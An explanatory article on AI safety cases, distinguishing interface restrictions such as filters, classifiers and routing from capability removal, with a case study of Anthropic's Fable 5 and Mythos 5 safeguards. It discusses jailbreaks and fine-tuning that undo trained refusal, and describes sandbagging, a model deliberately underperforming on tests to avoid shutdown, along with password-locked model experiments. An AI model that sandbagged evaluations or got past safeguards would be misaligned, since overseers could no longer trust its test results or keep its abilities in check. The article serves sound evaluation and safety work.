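# Interface restriction and capability removal in safety arguments about deployed AI systems

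## What a model can do and what a deployed product lets it do

Interface restriction and capability removal are two ways of limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) product does. With interface restriction, a developer leaves the model unchanged and puts limits around it, such as a filter that blocks certain questions. With capability removal, the developer alters the model, or trains it differently from the start, so that it lacks the ability. A user may not be able to tell which limit is in place, since the product gives no useful answer in either case. But the two give very different reasons to believe a product is safe, because a limit around a model can fail or be removed while the model keeps the ability.

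The difference between what a model can do and what a product lets it do matters most when a developer has to justify a deployment. Nuclear power, aviation and other industries where failures can do serious harm often justify their systems with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. A safety case has objectives (the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system and how, so an argument about a chatbot on a public website does not automatically apply to the same model inside another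 product.

### Model, weights and system

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm runs huge quantities of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights store whatever the model learns, including chemistry, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and change it.

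Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a much smaller set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans, or reward it for responses that human raters prefer, which is how many chatbots learn to be polite and to refuse some requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training, but it can have large effects. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, cite one method that drastically improved a language model's performance with between 0.1% and 1% of the computation used for pre-training.

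A company that offers a model as a product adds a chat window or other interface, standing instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt), filters, tools such as web search, rules about who may log in, and some monitoring. The deployed system is the model together with these additions. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The model and the additions often belong to different companies, as when one firm builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's general model.

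Legal and research texts do not use the terms "AI model" and "AI system" consistently. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of "AI model" were scarcer than definitions of "AI system" and often purely derivative. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture (the layout of the network), and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On their account a bare model is never a system, because only a system can take in anything from the world or affect it. Sharkey and colleagues instead treat a bare model as the simplest kind of system. The difference matters little for a safety claim, since both accounts place the system prompt outside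 the model.

A remedy can fail to address a problem when it ignores the boundary between a model and the product built on it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT from operating in Italy, citing the personal data used to train the underlying model, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restrictions applied to the service, whereas the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model, where the remedy would not affect it.

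### Capability

A model's behaviour can understate or overstate what it can do. A model may fail at a task it could do because the question was badly posed or because its training steers it towards refusing. It may also answer correctly without having the ability being tested, because it has memorised that answer or because the prompt contained it.

Philosophers have faced the same problem with human abilities since the early twentieth century. One long-standing proposal is that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. Applied to AI, this means a model can do X if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to. A model counts as trying to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. A rough behavioural check is whether its answer changes when relevant details of a question change and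 stays the same when irrelevant ones do. A model asked for the mass of two moles of water should answer 36 grams. It should answer 54 grams for three moles, and rewording the question should not change either answer. A model that answers 36 because the user told it to will fail this check, even though its answer is right.

To apply the definition, an evaluator chooses a wide range of questions and decides what counts as a correct answer. She runs the questions under several combinations of prompts, tools and settings, excludes outputs that were not attempts, such as refusals, and counts the successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any one combination, it has the ability, no matter how often it declined under the others. The result is weak if the model attempted only a small fraction of the questions. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation.

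Trained refusal makes a model attempt a task less often but has little effect on how well it does when it tries. In the limiting case, a model refuses so thoroughly that no input gets it to make an attempt. It might still be true that such a model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to insist that it can do the task. A practical solution for safety work is to let the test include a little training, so that a capability is whatever a model would reliably do if someone competently prompted it, equipped it or lightly trained it to do so. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning produces a new model, so success afterwards is only indirect evidence about the old one. But if the extra training is tiny compared with the original training, the most likely explanation is that the ability was already there.

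### Affordances and permissions

Whether a particular product can use the ability also depends on the system's available affordances. Sharkey and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research use this term for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system's surroundings offer it. Internet access is an affordance, and so is a tool for running code or a large population of users. Guardrails and filters work by taking affordances away. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, separate affordances from permissions, which are the system's authorisations to exercise its capabilities through those affordances. If a shop connects its support assistant to the payment system, the connection is an affordance, and the right to issue refunds without staff approval is a permission.

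With affordances in view, "can" splits into three, and Sharkey and colleagues give each sense its own name:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A trained chatbot whose weights sit unloaded in storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot has no contextual capability to chat, and a system without an internet connection has none to browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
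- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot reliably add six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator.

Giving a model a new affordance expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. So when a company says that its assistant "cannot" browse the web, the statement may be true but apply only to the assistant's current setup.

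Sharkey and colleagues count system prompts and attached databases as part of the system, so a change to either can change the system's absolute capabilities. In their example, a model that cannot mount cyberattacks has a system prompt containing the documentation for attack software, and the system may then show an ability that the weights alone do not supply. One could equally call the documentation an affordance. For anyone checking a safety claim, the label matters less than recording what is in the weights separately from what surrounds them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation for test reports, listing a system's architecture, parameters and version apart from the access method, tools and budget used to test it.

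### Three support assistants that will not discuss chemistry

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer-support assistant on a general model rented from an AI developer. A customer asks it to balance a chemical equation, and the assistant replies that it can only help with orders and deliveries. At least three different arrangements could produce that reply.

A retailer might place a filter between its customers and the model to catch chemistry questions and return a stock answer. This is interface restriction, which limits what the deployed system ordinarily does but leaves the ability in the model's weights. Chemistry is still one of the model's absolute capabilities, but it is no longer a contextual one.

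In another case, there is no filter, but the developer has fine-tuned the model to decline chemistry questions. This is suppression, a change to the weights that hides an ability without removing it. It is easy to mistake for removal because the developer has altered the model. Sharkey and colleagues class refusal as a propensity, a tendency to behave one way rather than another, and cite jailbreaks as evidence. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, would usually decline to write harmful or discriminatory material, but jailbreaks could still get it to produce such material, so it still had the ability.

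In the last case, the model can't do chemistry. The developer may have kept chemistry out of the training data or erased it from the weights afterwards. Both are capability removal, meaning a change to the model or a choice in training that leaves the weights without an ability that would take substantial resources to regain. The definition includes this difficulty because almost any model can learn chemistry if someone devotes enough resources to teaching it.

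### Changing the surroundings

Since the student sees the same reply each time, he can't tell from the conversation which assistant he is talking to. A better method is to imagine changing the assistant's surroundings and ask whether the ability comes back, and how much work that takes. "Surroundings" here means everything outside the weights, including anyone who might get hold of the weights and train them a little further. The table applies four such changes to the three assistants.

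| Change | Filter blocks chemistry | Model trained to refuse | Model without chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm builds a product on the same weights and adds no filter | Chemistry returns at once | Refusals continue | Still no chemistry |
| A customer finds a working jailbreak | Chemistry returns for that customer | Chemistry returns for that customer | Nothing to unlock; the model guesses |
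| Somebody with access to the weights fine-tunes them on a few chemistry examples | Unnecessary, since the filter does not travel with the weights | Refusals stop and chemistry returns, well beyond the examples | The model learns little more than the examples teach |
| The retailer adds a chemistry handbook to the assistant's database | Filter still blocks the questions | Refusals continue | Some correct answers appear, drawn from the handbook |

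The table's entries follow from the definitions, but a real model can fall between two columns. Training data that looks free of chemistry may still contain some, and an attempt to erase a subject from a model may only make the knowledge harder to elicit.

Removal is the weakest of the three limits when the system gains access to a chemistry handbook, although it is often assumed to be the strongest. The filter and the trained refusal both act on the topic of the question, so they still work when new information arrives, but a model whose chemistry knowledge has been removed can read the handbook like any other document. How much the handbook helps depends on the task, since looking up a boiling point is much easier than planning a synthesis. A developer who relies on removal therefore still has to monitor what the system can look up.

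Suppression and removal also differ in how much effort it takes to restore an ability, and the difference is a matter of degree. If an afternoon of fine-tuning restores a model's ability in chemistry, the ability was suppressed. If restoring it takes about as much data and computation as teaching chemistry to a model that never had the ability, it was removed. Many real cases will fall somewhere in between, and there is no agreed threshold. The effort required also depends on what access someone has. A jailbreak takes only patience and ordinary access to the product, while fine-tuning requires the weights or a developer who sells fine-tuning as a service. A refusal that a thief with the weights could remove in an afternoon may therefore hold up well enough against the retailer's customers.

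## Deciding whether a claim rests on inability or on restriction

A developer's claim that its product cannot help anyone build a biological weapon may rest on the model's weights lacking the ability or on the measures around the model. Each case needs a different argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the first an inability argument and the second a control argument, though "restriction argument" describes the second better.

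Clymer and colleagues explain the difference with a robber who might steal a diamond. We could be confident that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, or because the robber is in jail. The infant is no threat wherever he is, but the jailed robber is harmless only while the jail holds him. A third reason would be that the robber does not steal. They call the AI equivalent a trustworthiness argument, which is the natural category for models that have learned to refuse.

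### The premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues give the inability argument six premises:

- A red team, meaning a group that plays the part of the attacker, has identified ways in which users or the AI system could cause the harm if the system were unrestricted, for example if its weights were public.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful strategies. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the strategies.
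- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for example on demonstrations by people who can do them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
- The system will keep failing throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, even as it learns or as people modify it.
- The red team is about as good as real users, and the AI system itself, at finding harmful strategies.

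Proxy tasks are necessary because testing the harmful behavior itself would be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system survives and copies itself on the internet while making money. The suggested proxy task is to use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, since a system that can't do this is unlikely to be able to run a business. The inference only works if the proxy task is no harder than the strategy it stands for. Otherwise, a model could fail the proxy task and still be able to do the harmful thing.

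Inability arguments include premises about fine-tuning because a model's ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to its ability. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of the task done well, as the best available check. Failure under reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success, is weaker evidence of inability because this method can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. But supervised fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability. The demonstrations may be too few or too alike, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or the model may be able to do the task in a way that none of the demonstrations show. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not understand well when fine-tuning can be relied on. This is a serious limitation because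 the strength of an inability argument depends on how well the tests bring out what the model can do.

A claim of inability must hold for the whole deployment window, which is easy to overlook. A system that could not help with biological weapons on release day might learn missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, if its developer keeps training it on those conversations. The developer can monitor the system's abilities after release and withdraw it if they become dangerous, but withdrawal works only if the developer still controls every copy of the weights. An argument that relies on withdrawal therefore rests partly on restriction, not on inability alone. Alternatively, the developer can forecast how much the system could improve and show that it would still lack the dangerous ability.

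The red team also has to allow for scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a task, for example by breaking the task into steps or letting the model use tools. No red team will find the best scaffolding for every task, so the team has to show that it is competitive with the people it is worried about. This means identifying who they are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be.

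### What a restriction argument adds

A restriction argument relies on measures such as input and output filters, monitoring, or running the system in an isolated environment. The developer has to show that users and AI systems cannot evade these measures. The evidence has the same structure as in an inability argument, with methods such as red teaming, proxy tasks and fine-tuning, but the proxy tasks involve evading the measures.

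Clymer and colleagues also add the premise that the weights are secure, which an inability argument doesn't need. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter or monitoring, so evidence about how well the filter works would no longer be relevant to the risk.

The difference can be stated formally. Call any particular way of running the model a configuration, which includes any changes to the weights as well as the prompts, tools, filters and users. Let R be the set of configurations that somebody could realistically put the model in, and let M be the smaller set that the developer maintains. Let H(c) mean that someone, or the system itself, could cause the harm in configuration c. Then the two arguments need the following:

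- Inability: for every c in R, H(c) is false.
- Restriction: for every c in M, H(c) is false, and nobody runs the model outside M during the deployment window.

The last clause is a claim about people and institutions. It covers theft of the weights, a customer who fine-tunes the model, an engineer who switches off a filter, and a colleague who builds a new product on the same weights. The claim has to stay true, so the developer can't establish it just once. Published safety cases tend to give this little attention. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that no more than about 10% linked their claims to monitoring and governance actions after deployment.

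Much depends on which configurations count as realistic. R can't include every possible configuration, since enough further training could teach almost any model almost anything. But a developer must not shrink R by relying on its own security. If it leaves out every configuration that involves stolen weights because it assumes nobody will steal them, R becomes nearly the same as M, and the "inability" argument is actually a restriction argument. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by having the red team plan as if the system were open-sourced. A reader can test any safety case the same way, by supposing that the weights were made public. The argument rests on inability if it would still hold, and at least partly on restriction if any premise would become false.

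A developer that actually publishes the weights can't use a restriction argument, because it no longer maintains any set of configurations.

Removing an ability from a model does not automatically support an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning, the erasure of dangerous knowledge, among control measures, and they expect the developer to keep verifying that the model has not reacquired the knowledge. This classification is right if the knowledge can be restored with little effort, because somebody then has to keep watch over the weights. If the model still fails after serious attempts to retrain it, the removal can support an inability argument.

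The wording of a safety case is a poor guide to whether its argument rests on inability or on restriction, as these examples show. Lee and colleagues offer the second as a model claim.

| Statement | Argument it supports | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| "The bare model failed every task after we fine-tuned it on worked solutions." | Inability | The tasks represent the real harm, and fine-tuning brought out what the model could do |
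| "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints." | Restriction | Nobody runs the weights with a connection |
| "Our red team could not get past the output filter." | Restriction | Attackers are no better than the red team, and nobody runs the weights without the filter |
| "We erased the model's knowledge of pathogens." | Inability if the model still fails after fine-tuning, otherwise restriction | The model also fails when it has relevant documents to read |

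### Why tests of the finished product do not show inability

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. She sends a request through the public product, which has a filter that stops 99% of such requests, and gets nothing useful back. This result was certain if the model lacks the ability, but it was also 99% likely if the model has it. It should therefore raise her confidence that the model lacks the ability only from 50% to about 50.3%.

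Suppose instead that she fine-tunes the model on good demonstrations and tests it without the filter, and that a model with the ability would fail this test only one time in 20. A failure should then raise her confidence that the model lacks the ability to about 95%. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. A failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that a model with the ability would have been likely to succeed, and a restricted product is designed to prevent such a model from succeeding.

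Repeating the test through the product does little to show whether the model lacks the ability, because a filter that catches one version of a request will probably catch similar ones. An evaluator who sees a thousand requests blocked learns that the filter is good at blocking requests of that kind, which is useful evidence for a restriction argument. If she does get a dangerous answer through the product, she learns both that the model has the ability and that the restriction has failed.

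To decide whether a test cited in a safety case shows inability, a reader needs to know whether the filters were off, whether the model refused any questions, whether the tester counted refusals as failures, whether anyone fine-tuned the model, and whether it had the tools an attacker would give it. If the safety case leaves out any of this information, the test results can't support a claim about what the model is unable to do.

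### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed worked example of an inability argument. It shows how a developer could argue that a model is unable to increase the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably, even without safeguards. The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

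The template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for this claim because they do not think developers can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably. The claim divides into separate safety cases for cyber risk, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control, and for any other major risk area. A developer would have to show that this list is complete and that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. The template develops only the cyber case.

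That branch divides into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which do not resemble anything seen so far. Together they cover every possible attack. The developer cannot test for novel attacks, since nobody knows what they would look like, so the template instead uses evidence that the developer will monitor for them, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the system offline quickly in an emergency.

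The inability template therefore rests partly on restriction, because its half about novel attacks depends on the developer keeping control of the system. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source system offline, that harm might occur faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut a product down. They do not resolve these defeaters. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who write from the field of safety engineering, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough.

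For conventional attacks, the next step is to choose risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The worked example is a "technical non-expert" who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The system provides "uplift" if it lets that person perform like someone in a higher tier. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience, and the highest is well-resourced states that spend as much as $1 billion on an operation.

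Developers need to examine at least the easiest risk models, since a system that can't enable basic attacks is thought unlikely to enable harder ones. This is plausible, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI systems. A model could be of little use to a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask, and still save an expert months of work. Goemans and colleagues say the template's notion of uplift needs to be extended to cover larger or more frequent attacks as well as more skilled ones. They also note that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may need help from national authorities to learn about all the relevant risk models.

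The developer then turns the risk model into proxy tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the test-taker has to find a hidden string of characters in a computer system. These are easy to grade because the test-taker either finds the string or doesn't. One set of tasks covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The pass mark should match how well people at each tier would do with only an internet search to help them. Ideally the developer would measure this by experiment, although volunteers in a study may not behave like motivated criminals. One defeater at this step is that evaluators may choose tasks the system does badly, perhaps because of commercial pressure to release it. Another is that individual tasks may not test combinations of skills.

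Next the developer has to choose how to run the tests. In a human uplift study, people attempt the tasks with the system's help through a chat interface. In an automated evaluation, the system attempts the tasks itself, with or without hints from an evaluator. The template requires both where the risk model calls for them, because a skilled attacker could turn the model into an agent that acts on its own over many steps. The agent might do better than the attacker would by chatting, and an uplift study alone would not detect this.

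The final claims are that the system scored below the pass mark, that the evaluation contained no material errors, and that the evaluators brought out the system's ability as fully as the risk model requires. The last claim is usually the hardest to support.

### Under-elicitation and sandbagging

A model can score below its real ability because the evaluators did not try hard enough, which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic under-elicitation. To meet the highest standard for avoiding it, evaluators would try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding and fine-tune the model. They would do this on a separate set of practice tasks until the model no longer failed for silly reasons and further effort brought little improvement. An independent reviewer would then read the report and the transcripts of the test runs.

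The template does not always require this standard. Evaluators concerned only with unsophisticated attackers can put less effort into elicitation, because those attackers would too. This is reasonable, but the result then covers only the configurations a beginner could reach, and a developer who later wants to rely on it against a state attacker would need to test again. Readers of a safety case should check which attacker each result assumes, as well as the score.

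Even thorough evaluators can fall short of the best attackers. Some people who find ways to improve a model's performance will not publish them. A state may also have a private database of software vulnerabilities that is far better training data than anything the evaluators have, so its fine-tuning could succeed where theirs failed.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, for strategic reasons such as to avoid being shut down. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called the problem hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. A developer making an inability argument today would need evidence about its own model.

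Fine-tuning is the main defence against sandbagging, since it trains the model to do the task even if the model was previously holding back. Goemans and colleagues cite experiments by Greenblatt and others that tested this defence directly on "password-locked" models. The experimenters trained a model to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew it had the ability, and then tried to recover that ability without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which could be unavailable if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of the people demonstrating the task.

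This is encouraging for inability arguments about tasks that human experts already do well. It is less encouraging for tasks where the model might be better than its evaluators, because the best available demonstrations may teach it a worse method than the one it has. Password locks are also added by experimenters, and a model actively trying to hide an ability could behave differently. Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking how abilities grow across models of increasing size in the same family and looking more closely at any model that scores far below the trend.

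### Margin of safety and rising capabilities

Because some under-elicitation is likely, developers need a margin of safety, meaning the system should fall well short of the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the same task. If a model can do only a simple cyber exercise, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and a real autonomous attack. A single pass-or-fail test cannot measure the margin because a model that nearly passed gets the same result as one that came nowhere close.

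Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case shows how a developer might state the margin in advance. It includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training using over 10% of the computation that went into pre-training. Once the system's gains exceed that buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. Such a buffer gives the reader something definite to check because it marks the limit of realistic configurations.

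The margin may have to cover several attacker advantages at once. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative pass marks to account both for attackers who keep their improvements secret and for attackers with better training data. Clymer and colleagues use a margin to allow for new scaffolding. An attacker could have all of these advantages together, so a developer who shows that the margin is large enough for each one separately has not shown that it is large enough for all of them combined.

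Inability arguments become harder to sustain as models improve. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would count as unsafe without stronger protection. Near that level, it matters much more whether the tests measure the real danger, whether the threshold is set correctly, and whether the model is sandbagging, because a small error on any of these could reverse the conclusion.

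Clymer and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They rate inability arguments based on capability tests as potentially very strong but poorly suited to more advanced systems. They think a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks in a major economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as making enough money to keep itself running on the internet. They expect developers to rely on inability first, and then increasingly on restriction and trustworthiness.

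The AI Security Institute expects safeguard arguments usually to include some claims about inability, and gives safeguards against misuse as an example. A developer who argues that its filters stop malicious users must also argue that the system isn't capable of causing harm intentionally, because filters that stop users may not stop the system itself. This inability claim is narrower than "this system could not cause the harm", but it needs the same kind of evidence and is open to the same doubts about whether testing elicited the system's full capabilities.

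Most of the evidence considered so far comes from testing a finished model, which Feakins and colleagues think is too narrow. They point out that planes are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. They would like AI safety cases to cover development too, including changes to training that limit dangerous abilities. A developer who kept dangerous material out of the training data could include a record of that decision with its test results. The record would not prove inability, since the filtering may have missed something, but it would give a reason to expect the model to fail tests of dangerous abilities. If the model then failed as predicted, poor elicitation would be a less likely explanation.

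### Trained refusal presented as inability

The distinction between inability and restriction is easy to lose, and the paper by Lee and colleagues shows how. It classifies arguments for AI safety cases and provides templates for them. Its "capability-oriented" category includes a "control" argument and an "intrinsic" argument. The intrinsic argument is meant to show that a model's internal behaviour limits the risk, and refusal is the leading example.

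The sample intrinsic argument claims that the system is not capable of causing serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and that safety training makes the model refuse disallowed requests "across tested scenarios". If the second claim is meant to support the first, the argument fails, because the model's behavior in tested scenarios cannot establish what it would do after any modification. The developer needs a reason to think that the model also refuses in untested scenarios, and further testing might supply one. The developer also needs a reason to think that the refusal survives changes to the weights, which is a much bigger problem because a little fine-tuning can undo refusal.

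Lee and colleagues count a claim as control-based if refusal comes from a filter or other software around the model, and as intrinsic if it comes from training. This boundary between limits outside and inside the weights isn't the one that matters for inability, since training a model to refuse suppresses an ability without removing it. The kinds of evidence they suggest for capability-oriented arguments (inspecting mechanisms, evaluating alignment and red-teaming) do not include fine-tuning the model to see whether the ability comes back.

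Someone who fills in the template would reach a conclusion about every modification without evidence about any of them, even if the two parts are separate examples and neither is meant to support the other. Lee and colleagues may have meant them that way, since the layout leaves this open. The first part would then be an ordinary inability claim and the second a claim about behaviour, and the only mistake would be putting them under one heading. Lee and colleagues also say that their categories may overlap, but allowing an argument to belong to two categories does not supply a missing premise. The paper's summary of argument types makes the unsupported conclusion more likely, because it lists the intrinsic argument as deductive, meaning that the conclusion should follow with certainty if the premises are true. Yet the paper's abstract notes that the risks of AI systems shift through fine-tuning.

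The missing premises are in the same paper, in the sample control argument just above the intrinsic one. That argument treats the system as capable of serious harm. It also assumes that nobody will modify the system so that it can use those capabilities, and that nobody will steal the weights. A claim based on refusal needs both premises.

If the claim relies on the model's refusals, it becomes what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the model could cause harm but reliably does not. They make secure weights a prerequisite. They also warn that refusals may hold during testing and fail afterwards, because users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. A defensible claim would be that the model refuses certain requests from certain users through a certain product, as long as nobody but the developer can alter or copy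 the weights.

A model that refuses to do certain tasks may also be unable to do them. To show this, the developer would have to fine-tune the refusal away and find that the model still failed the tasks. The inability argument would then rest on those failures, and it would be just as strong if the model had never learned to refuse.

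## Finding where the limits of a deployed product sit

A developer who relies on restriction in a safety argument has to keep specific limits in place, so anyone checking the argument first needs to know what those limits are. Most commercial products have several. When an assistant refuses a request, the cause could be the model, the operator's instructions, a filter, or rules about who may use which version.

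Four questions help locate a limit: what it does to a request, which abilities it leaves in the weights, who can switch it off, and what record shows that it is on. Of the six kinds of limit below, only trained refusal changes the weights, and it hides abilities without removing them.

### Six layers of restriction

A model trained to refuse declines in its own words while writing its answer, and it tends to do so in every product built on the same weights. To measure trained refusal, a tester has to send requests with no system prompt and the filters off, which usually only the developer can arrange. Some developers also keep a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse, so that refusals don't lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

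System instructions are limits that a product's operator writes into the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, contains an example. The new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, and planned to correct the problem in training for later models. Other companies that build on the model write their own system prompts, so the change does not automatically reach their users.

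Classifiers are separate AI models that check for forbidden content. Some check the request, some check the answer as the main model writes it, and some check the main model's internal activity. When a classifier flags an exchange, the system blocks it or passes it to another component. The developer sets the classifier's sensitivity, and a stricter setting also blocks more harmless requests.

Routing sends a request to a different model, usually a weaker one. It is easy to miss because the user still gets a competent answer. The harm that answer could do depends on the second model, so the developer needs evidence about that model too.

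Limits on tools and actions restrict a system's affordances and permissions, and they sit in the software that carries out the model's requests. The model's written answers may still help a person perform a blocked action by hand, unless the operator also restricts the output, for instance to a fixed list of replies.

Access tiers give different customers different limits on the same weights. A claim about the public tier says nothing about the others.

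| Layer | Who can switch it off | Record that shows it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Anyone who can fine-tune the weights | Refusal rates with no system prompt and no classifiers |
| System instructions | The product's operator | The current text of the system prompt |
| Classifiers | The developer, for everyone or for chosen customers | Block notices, logs of how often they fire, and tests on requests they should catch |
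| Routing | The developer, and sometimes the customer's engineers | A notice naming the model that answered |
| Tools and actions | The operator, and sometimes the user | The list of permissions and a log of actions |
| Access tiers | The developer, by approving an account | Eligibility rules and a list of the safeguards that each tier lifts |

The most informative evidence comes from running the same test on the least restricted version first, then repeating it as each layer of restriction is added. The layer that lowers the score is the one limiting the product on that test. If the score is already low on a helpful-only version, and the testers worked hard to elicit the ability, the developer can begin to make an inability argument.

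Outsiders usually can't tell where a deployed product's limits sit, but the form of a refusal gives them some information. An error code suggests a classifier, and a notice that another model answered suggests routing. A polite refusal in ordinary prose could come from either training or system instructions.

### One model released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software. Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to such partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

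Fable 5 has new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. They supplement older classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags and decides whether to block it, taking the probe's result into account.

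What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the user sees a notice. Software that connects through the API gets a refusal with a code for the reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback to another model. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and record each fallback as a session event.

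Anthropic reports in its launch post that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure shows how often they interrupt ordinary users, but not how many dangerous requests they catch. A better guide to that is ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had usually worked on the task for a while before they intervened.

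The two models behind Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, differ widely in cyber capability. In a test based on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences absent, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off and reports no capability scores for Fable 5. It reasons that the classifiers fire consistently on such tasks, so Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. This inference is reasonable for people who ask openly, but it does not cover people who disguise their requests. The launch post also reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks, but those evaluations involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. Anthropic tested resistance to evasion separately.

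The name "Mythos 5" covers more than one configuration. Glasswing partners got the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still in place. The launch post calls this arrangement Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another. A reader therefore needs a list of the safeguards lifted for each group, not just the product name. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both products for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests.

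### A safeguard that users could not see

The first version of the June *System Card* described a different safeguard on frontier-model development. It would limit the model's effectiveness on requests such as designing the computing infrastructure for training large models and, unlike the other safeguards, would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a light form of fine-tuning instead of switching to an Opus model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many users objected, and on June 11 Anthropic revised the card to describe a fallback to an Opus model, like the one for the other subjects.

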